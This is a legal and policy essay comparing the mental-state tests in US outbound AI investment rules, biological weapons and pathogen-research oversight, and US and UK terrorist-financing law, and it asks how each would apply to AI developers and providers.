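The pitch is strong evidence that the start-up intends a military use. If the start-up does intend one, the rule bans the investment, even if farmers provide all of its revenue. Even if the founders call the pitch a sales exercise and the ministry never replied, a failed sale does not change what they intended. Dropping the idea before the fund invested would change it. The targeting version need not exist yet, because part 850 defines "develop" to include design research and design concepts. Early technical work would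 therefore count, though a single slide with no work behind it probably would not.

Whether the fund can invest depends on what it knew or could have found out. If it read the pitch, it has actual knowledge and can't invest. If it asked nothing but the pitch was on the start-up's website, it still had reason to know.

If the founders hid the pitch from a fund that asked about military customers, searched the databases and obtained a written assurance, the fund probably had no knowledge of it, so the investment was lawful when it was made. If the fund later gains actual knowledge of the pitch, it has 30 days to notify Treasury. Treasury can still conclude after receiving the notice that the fund had knowledge when it invested.

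In the opposite case, the start-up trains a general chatbot with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, sells it only to schools and turns the defence ministry away. Despite the founders' peaceful intentions, the rule bans the investment if the fund knows the size of the training run or would have learned it by asking. If the training run used only 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the fund could invest but would have to notify Treasury. The ban would still apply at that size if the model had trained mainly on biological sequence data.

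The combination still does not cover a small model whose developer has no military plans when the fund invests. If the army adopts the model two years later, the original investment remains lawful unless the fund was aware when it invested that adoption was highly probable. The fund would have to check again before investing more.

### Penalties and the first enforcement case

The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is higher. PolicyRisk's *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025) reported that Treasury raised the fixed sum to $377,700 for 2025. The California fund could therefore face a civil penalty of up to $4 million. Treasury can also force an investor to sell a prohibited investment. A wilful violation is a crime, with the same maximum fine and prison term as in export law, according to the copy of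 the regulations at CustomsMobile.

The investor's state of mind also affects the size of a civil penalty. The U.S. Treasury's non-binding *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025) distinguishes simple negligence, gross negligence, intentional action and wilfulness. Officials also consider the seniority of the people who "knew or should have known". Self-disclosure can reduce a penalty, but a whistleblower's report generally does not count as self-disclosure if senior management did not authorise it.

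Treasury was already pursuing possible violations in May 2025, according to Cooley's *US Outbound Investment Enforcement Is Now Live* (2025). Treasury received about 100 notifications, covering semiconductors and AI, in the programme's first 21 months. It issued its first penalty in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

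Treasury fined Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, $200,000. In April 2025, a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled had invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi had to notify Treasury of the investment and did not, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). The penalty was more than twice the investment, so Treasury must have relied on the fixed maximum. *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罰* (方, 2026) reported that Treasury did not explain how it reached the figure.

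Noematrix's technology has uses in logistics, housework and food processing, so the investment was probably notifiable under the robot-control test. If so, the first case depended on a peaceful intended use that the company advertised and an investor could hardly have missed. The case did little to test the harder questions about hidden military plans or what a diligent inquiry should uncover. When Treasury announced the penalty, it had not yet penalised anyone for a prohibited AI investment.

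### The 2025 Act and the proposal to drop both tests

On 18 December 2025, Congress gave the programme a statutory basis with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which expires after seven years. The Act lets Treasury set the technical parameters for AI and four other sectors, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). It also extends the programme to more countries, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*). The current AI tests remain in force because investors must follow part 850 until Treasury issues new regulations (HSF Kramer, 2026).

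Treasury proposed the replacement, part 851, on 22 October 2026. It would ban investment in any covered company that develops a "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). The term would cover practically anything that runs on an AI model, including agent software, drones and industrial robots, as Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains. It does not require superhuman ability. Comments are due by 7 December 2026, and the Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027.

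The proposal drops the compute thresholds and the intended-use tests for AI. Rhodium Group attributes the change to the speed of progress, which has made it impossible to identify advanced models with a single benchmark. That is a good reason to drop a fixed operation count, but less clearly a reason to drop the intended-use tests, which work for models of any size. A ban on investing in all AI would make those tests redundant, though, and officials would not have to prove what a Chinese company planned to do.

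The new ban would cover both versions of the Hangzhou start-up, as well as a third that only counted crops. The proposal makes the same trade-off as BIS's November rule on data centres, and Treasury may find the burden on harmless businesses acceptable for investments in rival countries. A government could hardly use this approach to regulate its own AI industry, because it would have to ban the whole industry.

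The investor's knowledge would still matter. Part 850 already forbids Americans who are executives at foreign firms from "knowingly directing" an investment that would be prohibited for a US person. They can avoid liability by staying out of the negotiations, the documents and the decision. According to Rhodium Group, the proposal would also require them to notify Treasury personally of any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. For AI investments, though, an executive would only have to know that the company developed an AI system, not what the system was for.

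## Biological weapons law and research oversight: purpose and anticipated results

The biological weapons treaties and the main US criminal statute depend on purpose because vaccine makers and hospital laboratories need some of the same microbes as a weapons programme. Banning those microbes would stop the medical work too. Treasury, by contrast, can propose to ignore what Chinese companies plan to do with AI because it is willing to block harmless investments along with dangerous ones. In addition to purpose, US rules on risky research use a second trigger, an experiment's likely results, so they can cover a scientist who only wants a better vaccine.

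### The general-purpose criterion

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and has 189 member states. Under Article I, they may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this test the general-purpose criterion, though the phrase does not appear in the treaty. A vaccine plant can lawfully hold a small stock of a deadly microbe, but the state is in breach if that stock grows far beyond what any vaccine could need.

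The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a similar test. Article II treats toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. This treaty refers directly to intention, while the Biological Weapons Convention depends on whether a justification exists. The difference has limited effect, because under either treaty a sincere peaceful intention does not excuse a stockpile that is much too large.

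The criterion covers agents that do not exist yet. A closed list of banned agents would have been easier to apply, but many dangerous substances have ordinary uses, and a list written in 1972 would have left out every agent not yet discovered or built. A weapons programme could also have escaped the list by slightly altering an agent on it. Compute thresholds go out of date as lists do. In Senate testimony about pathogen research, Wolinetz (2024) argued that oversight has to be flexible because policy seldom moves as fast as science.

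The Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules of chemicals determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check, but they don't define what counts as a chemical weapon. Chlorine is on none of them because industry uses huge amounts of it, yet a state that fills a shell with chlorine has made a chemical weapon. The Institute for Law & AI's advice to use compute thresholds as a filter would give AI rules much the same structure.

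A purpose test is hard to enforce because purpose is hard to prove, and the biological treaty has no inspectors. Between 1997 and 2000, a CIA contractor secretly studied Soviet-made bomblets to learn how well they would spread biological agents. *The New York Times* revealed the project in September 2001, and its legality is still disputed. The work looks protective if its purpose was to prepare defences, but Article I also bans equipment designed to deliver agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and a bomblet is designed to do that whoever owns it. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, expects that controls on materials or knowledge will have difficulty stopping well-funded states, and has turned to ways of making such weapons less attractive to governments.

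### Section 175: a weapons purpose, or no good reason

The U.S. Congress made the treaty's ban a federal crime in 1990, and stated in the same Act that it did not intend to restrict peaceful research. The main offence is section 175(a) of Title 18, the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. A prosecutor has to prove that:

- the defendant made, obtained, kept or passed on something, or attempted, threatened or conspired to do so
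- the thing was a biological agent, a toxin or a delivery system
- the defendant acted knowingly, which excludes a courier who has no idea what is in a sealed parcel
- the defendant acted "for use as a weapon".

The maximum sentence is life in prison, and the section applies abroad if the offender or the victim is a US national.

The last element, "for use as a weapon", includes any purpose other than "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes" under section 175(c), which FindLaw's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* reproduces. A prosecutor can therefore prove this element by showing a plan to poison one business partner, without showing a plan for war or terrorism.

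Section 175(a) also covers anyone who "knowingly assists a foreign state or any organization" to do these things. Suppose the client in the chemistry example were growing microbes for a state weapons programme. Founders who knew this could face a life sentence even if they wanted only their fee, because the helper does not have to share the weapons purpose.

Section 175(b) creates a separate offence that requires no weapons purpose and carries a maximum sentence of ten years. It applies to anyone who knowingly possesses an agent, toxin or delivery system of a type or in a quantity that is not "reasonably justified" by a peaceful purpose in the circumstances. Congress added it in October 2001, during the anthrax mail attacks. It would cover a collector who keeps a deadly toxin at home with no plans for it. It excludes agents still in their natural surroundings, so a farmer does not commit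 a crime by owning soil that contains dangerous bacteria.

This offence brings the treaty's type-and-quantity test into criminal law. The prosecutor must prove that no reasonable justification existed, but need not prove what the defendant intended. The text is unclear on whether defendants must also know that their reasons are inadequate. Federal courts often read "knowingly" to require knowledge of the facts that make conduct criminal, but a person can know all those facts and still sincerely believe that a hobby justifies the risk.

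### How prosecutors have tried to prove purpose

Cheng Le, a New York man, tried to buy the poison ricin on a dark-web market in 2014. The seller was an undercover FBI agent, who sent a harmless substitute. Because Le never held any real toxin, prosecutors charged him with an attempt and relied on his messages to the agent, in which he had discussed killing people without detection and reselling the poison. A jury convicted him in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to 16 years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Le* (2018).

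Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, kept laboratory equipment and bacterial cultures at home for exhibits about biotechnology. Emergency workers noticed them in May 2004, when his wife died of heart failure, and the FBI began an investigation. Its subpoenas cited section 175. The bacteria were harmless, and Kurtz's years of public exhibitions explained why he had them. The grand jury charged him only with mail and wire fraud, over how he had obtained the cultures, and a judge dismissed the charges in 2008. The case shows that an innocent person can face four years of proceedings even if a purpose test clears them.

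The Supreme Court has been wary of reading such tests literally. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and car. She plainly had no peaceful purpose, so the statute's words covered her. The Court still reversed the conviction because Congress had not clearly said that the statute should reach a local assault. Le made a similar argument about section 175, but it was rejected.

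### Select agents: a list with no purpose test

The select agent rules, by contrast, are based on a government list of especially dangerous agents and toxins. A laboratory must register before it holds one, apart from some exempt amounts and uses, and the FBI screens the people who will have access. Congress enacted a related criminal provision, section 175b, in 2001 and extended it in 2002, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*. It makes unregistered possession a crime and bars certain people, such as those with serious criminal convictions, from having the agents at all.

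A cancer researcher who knowingly keeps a listed agent without registering therefore commits a crime, even if their purpose is peaceful. Someone who tries to poison people with an unlisted agent does not break these rules but does break section 175(a). As in export control, the list makes routine enforcement easy, and a purpose rule covers what the list misses. Mental state still matters under the list-based rules, since a person who transfers a select agent is guilty if they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, that the recipient has not registered.

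### Could training a model meet the weapons-purpose test?

Federal law defines a biological agent as a micro-organism, infectious material or a component of either, and a delivery system essentially as a device for spreading agents or toxins. A trained model is a file of numbers, so it is not an agent, a toxin or a delivery system. A developer could break section 175 only in connection with someone's physical agent, for example by assisting or conspiring with a weapons programme.

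That is possible for the founders who know what their client does, but it is much harder to see how it could apply to a company that trains a general model. Biological abilities can emerge from general frontier models as well as from models trained mainly on biological data, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* (2025). A company might include virology textbooks in its training data to sell a good research assistant. It may also be practically certain that one of its many millions of users will ask for help with a weapon. But that belief does not give the company a weapons purpose, and the company doesn't know of any particular state or organisation it is assisting.

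The type-and-quantity test would not help much either, even if Congress extended it to models. It works for microbes because a research laboratory rarely needs more than a small amount of a dangerous agent, so a large stock is suspicious. A general-purpose model has an obvious commercial justification at any size. The test would be more useful against a narrow model whose only plausible function is designing weapons.

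Another federal statute, Section 842(p) of Title 18, comes closer to covering AI. It criminalizes teaching someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information on making one, with the intent that someone will use the information in a violent federal crime. Intent is not required if the teacher knows that the particular recipient intends such a crime. Because the statute requires no physical agent, it could in principle cover an employee who knowingly helps a terrorist use a model. It would fit poorly if a model answers a stranger's question and no employee sees the exchange. A court would have to decide whose knowledge counts, and the company's tests for biological risk would show at most that it knew what the model could do.

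### What an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce

The US government's policies on dangerous biological research depend much less on why a scientist does the work. They are conditions on federal funding rather than criminal statutes, and they cover "dual-use" research, whose results someone could misuse, and "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. A September 2014 policy covered 15 listed pathogens and required federally funded scientists to alert their institutions to possible dual-use problems, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*.

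In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more experiments would need special review, though fewer than under a proposal that had alarmed many scientists the year before. An experiment triggered review if researchers could "reasonably anticipate" that it would have one of several listed outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. The U.S. government uses the same phrase in its account of the 2022 funding law on which it based the policy.

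The U.S. government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) treats a result as reasonably anticipated if people with relevant scientific expertise would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". It does not have to be the most likely result, or even have a 50% chance. An experiment that will probably weaken a pathogen still needs review if experts see a real chance that it will make the pathogen stronger. Results that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. The scientist's own hypothesis counts as a reasonably anticipated result because a hypothesis is an expectation about what will happen.

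The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, makes the initial judgement. The investigator must consider the range of views that qualified colleagues would probably hold, but does not have to poll them. The test can therefore cover a scientist who never thought about the danger. In that respect it resembles "reason to know", but it concerns a future event and requires a far lower probability than the export rules or even BIS's failed 2004 proposal.

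This low threshold was tolerable because the consequences of meeting it were fairly mild. A committee at the institution reviewed research that met it, followed by the funding agency, and work involving possible pandemic pathogens also went through a department-level review. The researchers had to weigh risks against benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. If a study produced a dangerous result that nobody had anticipated, they had to stop work and report the result, and the study then went through the same review.

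### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order told agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research and to prepare a new policy. Its definition of this research depended partly on whether the work would "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes. "Seek" refers to purpose and "achieve" to the actual result, so a scientist's failure to foresee a danger mattered less than it had under the 2024 policy. Experts soon called the wording vague and overly broad. However, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of tighter rules, gave the order cautious support.

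The replacement took more than fourteen months. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* dates the new policy to 20 July 2026, although the government announced it on 28 July. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) restores the foresight test alongside the other two. It bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome and that could seriously harm society.

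| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | A listed outcome that experts would reasonably anticipate, or that occurs | A listed outcome that the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving |
| Agents covered | Listed agents, plus any pathogen that could become a pandemic threat after modification | Any biological agent |
| First judgement | Principal investigator | Principal investigator, who must attest to it in writing |
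| Later review | Institution, funding agency and sometimes its parent department | Institution, funding agency and a new national review body |
| Unexpected dangerous result | Stop, report and undergo review | Stop immediately and report within 24 hours |
| Effect of meeting the test | Extra oversight | No federal funding |

"Seeks" concerns the immediate aim of an experiment, whereas section 175 concerns the reason behind it. Suppose a scientist tries to make a virus more transmissible to test a vaccine against it. Because the purpose is peaceful, the scientist commits no offence under section 175. But the experiment seeks a listed outcome, so the policy bars federal funding for it if it could seriously harm society. A footnote says that officials should weigh the medical benefits against the harm, so the scientist could argue that the benefits justify the experiment, but the footnote doesn't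 clearly exempt it.

A second, wider category is "potential" dangerous research, which "could potentially result in" a listed outcome. It may go ahead with federal money only after the national review body has reviewed it and recommended that it falls outside the ban. The policy repeats the 2024 definition of a "non-trivial likelihood" for research with the potential for such an outcome, but it never defines "substantial risk". An experiment with a 5% chance of a dangerous result presumably needs review, but a scientist can't tell from the text whether 5% is also enough for a ban.

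The policy treats unexpected results more strictly than its predecessor did. Work that began with a harmless aim and a low risk can still become dangerous research once it "achieves" a listed outcome. The scientist faces no penalty for the unexpected result if they stop and report it. But for "failure to recognize and report" it, the laboratory can lose its funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. Those words could cover an honest scientist who misread the data, so this part of the policy is closer to negligence or even strict liability than to a knowledge rule.

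A false attestation could also lead to liability under the False Claims Act. Funding agreements must state, in language taken from the Act, that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. The Act allows the government to recover three times its loss from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim, and "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A lawsuit over the attestation would therefore depend on what the researcher or university knew or chose not to find out, whereas reviewers judge the experiment by what experts would expect.

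By late 2026 the new policy had replaced the old one, but the arrangements for carrying it out were still incomplete. Funding agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions, and their parent departments have until 16 January 2027. Projects that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had flagged stay paused until its requirements are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The suspension therefore cannot end until both the guidance and the review body exist.

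### Vagueness and self-assessment

Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes Lipsitch as saying that the ways the policy could be applied "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the aim is to chill all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology objected to the broad definitions and would rather see investment in safe facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

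The suspension partly supports these complaints. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects have been on hold since 2025 and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others are antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. Scientists also complained that they cannot tell in advance whether an experiment would break the rules.

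The government argues that the old system was worse. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's preparedness office, describes the policy as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several "complex and subjective" ones. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, promised "clear, enforceable safeguards", according to VOA. The policy is simpler to describe, but its standard is not clear because its most important phrase has no definition. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the 2024 policy an A minus and found it "a lot clearer and more specific" than earlier guidance. That policy came with worked examples and a phrase-by-phrase explanation of its test, and the agencies could add both to the new one.

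Self-assessment is a separate problem, because a scientist who wants a grant has a reason to rate the risk as low. Scientists also disagree in good faith about unlikely results. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) names "independent, top-down assessments" as the remedy. Under the policy, funding agencies check the attestations and look for dangerous projects that researchers failed to flag. The national body may also audit up to 25% of the statements that a project carries no such risk.

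These checks are an improvement, but the outside experts still mainly see projects that someone has flagged. The review body can make an audit as small as it likes, since 25% is a maximum. The agency's own check probably matters more, because it applies to every proposal considered for funding.

In 2022 Boston University responded to criticism of one of its studies by saying that the work had no federal funding and so fell outside the rules, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The 2026 policy partly closes that gap. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences money must assess all their research in the field and report each year any dangerous projects funded from other sources. A private company with no federal life-sciences money is only strongly encouraged to do the same, and the policy acknowledges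 that banning its research would require a new statute. Critics have also wanted more openness, and the policy requires the review body to name its members and publish an annual report.

### Computational work and forecasts before training

The 2026 policy places few restrictions on AI. It does not ban purely computational research, even using software to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concern. The funding rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the design in a laboratory. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but the policy does not ban using AI in hazardous projects (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). In 2022, NIH advisers were already discussing software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread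 faster (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022).

This boundary makes sense for preventing laboratory accidents, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. It is less convincing as protection against misuse, because someone else could make the design in a laboratory that ignores the policy. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026), a satire by a virologist, contrasts the several layers of regulation on virology with the freedom of other industries to regulate themselves.

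SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, was a closer parallel to the anticipated-result review. It would have required a developer to write a protocol on the foreseeable risks of catastrophic misuse before training a covered model, according to the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026). The developer would have had to review the protocol every year and show it to the attorney general on demand. As in biology, the people who wanted to do the work would have been the first to judge its dangers, in writing and before they began. But no outside body would have had to approve the protocol before training.

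Forecasting also differs between the two fields. A biologist usually changes one organism in a planned way to test a hypothesis, and can look up similar experiments. A developer trains a general model to improve at thousands of tasks at once, possibly at a size nobody has tried before. Experts might agree that the next model will be better at biology but disagree about whether it will give a novice meaningful help with a weapon. A "non-trivial likelihood" test could then cover nearly every frontier training run, because few experts would rule out such help. Under a stricter test such as "substantial risk", the outcome would depend on which experts the regulator asked.

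One alternative to relying on foresight, described by the Belfer Center, is to treat AI developers like keepers of wild animals, who are liable for certain injuries even if they took the utmost care. Supporters argue that a model, like a tiger, remains unpredictable after training, and that filters only contain the danger. This rule would end disputes over what the developer should have anticipated, but it would apply only after someone had been harmed, and a company might be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

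The biological rule on unexpected results would be easier to apply to AI than the requirement to forecast results. The law could require developers to stop training and notify a regulator within 24 hours if a test showed a listed ability, whether or not anyone had expected it. Developers would have to run these tests during training, at intervals set by the regulator, because otherwise they could avoid the duty to report by not testing.

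## Terrorist financing law: intending, knowing or suspecting where money goes

Financial law makes a bank identify its customers, monitor their payments and report suspicious ones to the government, so a bank cannot avoid its duty to report by declining to look. The underlying criminal offences all cover much the same act, giving money or help to terrorists, but they require different mental states. Some apply only if the giver intends or knows of a planned crime, one requires the giver to know who the recipient is, and a British offence can apply even if the giver suspected nothing.

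### Helping a crime and helping a group

Two American offences of "material support" have been central to the Justice Department's terrorism cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Material Support*. Section 2339A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, passed in 1994, applies to anyone who provides support "knowing or intending" that someone will use it to prepare or carry out a listed crime. The list has more than thirty entries, including the biological and chemical weapons offences.

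Section 2339B of the U.S. Code, *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, was passed in 1996. It covers the same kinds of support but requires knowledge about the recipient instead. The giver must know either that the US government has designated the organisation as terrorist or that the organisation has engaged in terrorism. The giver does not have to know what the organisation will do with the support.

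Section 2339C, added in 2002, covers only funds. The giver must intend or know that the money will go towards an attack on civilians, or towards a crime under one of several anti-terrorism treaties. Congress took this wording almost unchanged from Article 2 of the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (1999), which came into force in April 2002. Under both texts, the giver is guilty even if nobody spends the money on an attack.

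| Law | What the person provides | Required mental state | Maximum prison term if nobody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2339A | Almost any property or service | Knows or intends that it will help a listed crime | 15 years |
| Section 2339B | The same | Knows that the recipient is a designated group or engages in terrorism | 20 years |
| Section 2339C | Funds | Intends or knows that they will pay for an attack or treaty crime | 20 years |
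| Financing Convention, Article 2 | Funds | The same as section 2339C | Left to each state |
| UK Terrorism Act 2000, section 17 | Money or other property | Knows, or has reasonable cause to suspect, that it will or may serve terrorism | 14 years |

Suppose a donor sends money to a clinic run by a designated group, expecting the clinic to buy beds. If the donor knows about the designation, section 2339B applies, but sections 2339A and 2339C do not. If the donor instead gives the money to a man who belongs to no group, knowing that he will use it to buy explosives and bomb a station, sections 2339A and 2339C apply, but section 2339B does not. Section 2339B requires knowledge about the recipient rather than about how the money will be used, so it is not simply an easier version of the other two offences.

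Access to an AI model fits the definition of material support, which includes intangible property, services and expert advice. If the client in the chemistry example were an armed group planning a nerve-agent attack on an American city, the founders who knew of the plan would violate section 2339A even if they wanted only their fee. If the client were a designated group that used the model to run its payroll, founders who knew the group's identity would violate section 2339B. The reckless founders, who only suspect, would violate neither section unless a court found wilful blindness.

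The Convention probably does not cover supplying an AI model. It defines funds broadly, as "assets of every kind", but the International Court of Justice has held that it covers the movement of funds and not the provision of weapons, according to *Terrorist Financing Convention*, an encyclopaedia article. Article 5 requires states to make a company liable when someone responsible for managing or controlling it commits the offence in that role. A state could meet this minimum without holding a company liable based on what a junior engineer knew.

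### Why section 2339B requires no violent intent

The leading case on section 2339B is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A human rights group and its president wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a designated group, how to settle disputes peacefully under international law and how to petition the United Nations. Other plaintiffs wanted to support a Tamil group. The plaintiffs feared prosecution and argued that the government should have to prove an intent to further the supported group's violence, at least where the support consisted of speech.

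The Court rejected this by six votes to three. The statute specifies what a person must know and does not require intent to further terrorism. Sections 2339A and 2339C refer to the use of the support for violent crimes, so Congress knew how to write such a requirement. It left that language out of section 2339B in 1996, and again in 2004 when it clarified what the giver had to know.

The Court then considered whether the First Amendment allowed this. Congress had found that terrorist groups are "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution helps that conduct. Chief Justice Roberts accepted the finding for three reasons that would apply to many kinds of help. First, a group can divert aid meant for peaceful work, or use it to free up money for weapons. Second, support gives the group legitimacy, which helps it recruit and raise funds. Third, these groups do not keep their social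 work separate from their attacks. People remained free to campaign for the PKK independently, because the statute covers only support given to a group or in coordination with it.

Justice Breyer objected in dissent that lessons in human rights law are not interchangeable with money, since learning how to petition the UN gives a group no more cash for explosives. Independent campaigning probably gives a group more legitimacy than coordinated teaching does, yet the government agreed that independent campaigning was lawful. In cases of pure speech or association, Breyer would have required proof that the defendant intended to help terrorism, knew that the support was significantly likely to do so, or was wilfully blind to that likelihood.

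The dissent is more convincing about teaching, because the majority relied on fairly speculative ways the PKK might misuse international law. But the dissent would do little to protect an AI company. Breyer accepted that money, goods and even computer training are interchangeable with resources for violence, and he would normally have allowed convictions for such support without the extra proof. A capable model saves a group labour much as a donated programmer would.

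### The British test: reasonable cause to suspect

A person commits an offence under section 17 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 if they arrange for money or other property to reach someone else and "knows or has reasonable cause to suspect" that it "will or may" serve terrorism. Sally Lane and John Letts faced this charge for sending money overseas after their son had travelled to territory in Syria held by Islamic State (ISIS). Before the trial, their lawyers argued that prosecutors had to prove the parents actually suspected that the money might be used for terrorism.

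The UK Supreme Court held unanimously in *R v Sally Lane and John Letts* (2018) that a person can commit a terrorist funding offence without actually suspecting that the money might go to terrorism. It is enough that a reasonable person with the information available to the accused would have suspected it. The Court specified that "would" does not mean "might or could".

Lord Hughes relied mainly on the history of the wording. The Acts of 1976 and 1984 made it an offence to give money "knowing or suspecting" that it might be used for terrorism. Parliament replaced "suspecting" with "having reasonable cause to suspect" in 1989, and the only plausible purpose of the change was to remove the need for actual suspicion. Section 19 of the current Act, which requires some people to report what they learn at work, still contains the words "believes or suspects". Courts normally presume that a serious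 offence requires a guilty mind, but the presumption could not override such clear wording.

The parents' lawyers had compared the offence to strict liability, but the Court disagreed because a person with no information pointing to terrorism would be innocent. The solicitor Barnard, in *Is it right to criminalise those who carelessly but unintentionally fund terrorism?*, replied that the offence requires no intention, recklessness, negligence or suspicion. That goes too far, because failing to suspect what a reasonable person would suspect is a form of negligence. His broader complaint is fairer, since the offence carries up to 14 years in prison without requiring the gross carelessness that the Model Penal Code would demand. In 2019 a jury convicted the parents over a single payment of £223, and the judge gave them 15-month suspended sentences.

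This test would cover the negligent company in the chemistry example, whose staff read the client's odd requests without thinking about them. It is narrower in one respect than the US Treasury's investment rule, because Section 17 is based on the information the accused had, while the Treasury rule also counts facts that a diligent inquiry would have uncovered.

The words "or may" would cause problems if Parliament copied them into a law on AI services. Any reasonable provider with 100 million users would suspect that one of them may use its model for terrorism. If the suspicion test applied to users as a group, every large provider would be guilty as soon as the law took effect, whereas if it applied to each user separately, a provider would be liable only when it held information about that person. Testing each user separately is closer to the existing offence, because section 17 concerns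 particular property that reaches a particular recipient.

### Civil liability for a general service

In a civil case, American courts faced the problem of a service with countless users. In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul for ISIS. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a 2016 statute that makes a person liable for aiding and abetting an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS recruited and raised funds on their platforms.

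In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the claim. It took its three-element framework from an older appeals court decision, *Halberstam v. Welch*. Someone must have committed a wrongful act, the defendant must have been generally aware of playing a role in illegal activity, and the defendant must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong itself. The family had met the first two elements, but the companies' general knowledge that they were playing some part in what ISIS did was not enough to meet the third.

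The assistance had to relate to the attack on the nightclub, and the family did not allege that the gunman had planned it on any of the platforms. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and their algorithms recommended its videos just as they recommended cookery videos. The family complained mostly that the companies had failed to remove content, but could point to no duty to remove it. The Court weighs help and knowledge together, so weak evidence of one requires stronger evidence of the other, and here both were weak. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, Justice Thomas compared the companies to phone providers, which nobody would accuse of aiding drug deals made over their networks.

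A company that offers a chatbot to the public could use much of this reasoning. It deals with nearly all its users at arm's length, and knowing that some of them must be terrorists does not connect it to any attack. But a chatbot writes its own answers, whereas Twitter's algorithms passed on what ISIS had written. If a chatbot calculated how much explosive an attacker needed, that help would be far more direct than recommending a video, and the saved conversation could link the company's service to the attack, a connection the Alassaf family lacked.

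Direct help without knowledge would still not be enough for liability. If no employee saw the conversation, a court would probably find that the company had not consciously taken part. The claim would be much stronger if a safety team had read the conversation, recognised the plan and left the account open. The company could argue that it merely failed to act, but that would be a strained description if its service kept writing answers for the attacker. A company that built a custom model for the group would be in an even worse position, because it would have given the group special treatment.

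The Court also noted that the platforms screened hardly any content before users posted it, which made their relationship with ISIS look more passive. Many AI companies check prompts and answers automatically, so they learn more about their users than Twitter did in the Court's account. If checking makes a company easier to sue under this decision, a cautious lawyer may advise it to check less.

*Taamneh* does not limit the criminal offence in section 2339B, which does not require an attack. A company that sells an account to a group it knows is designated commits that offence even if the group uses the model only to translate leaflets. The law is less certain if the company knows that the group must have some accounts but cannot tell which ones.

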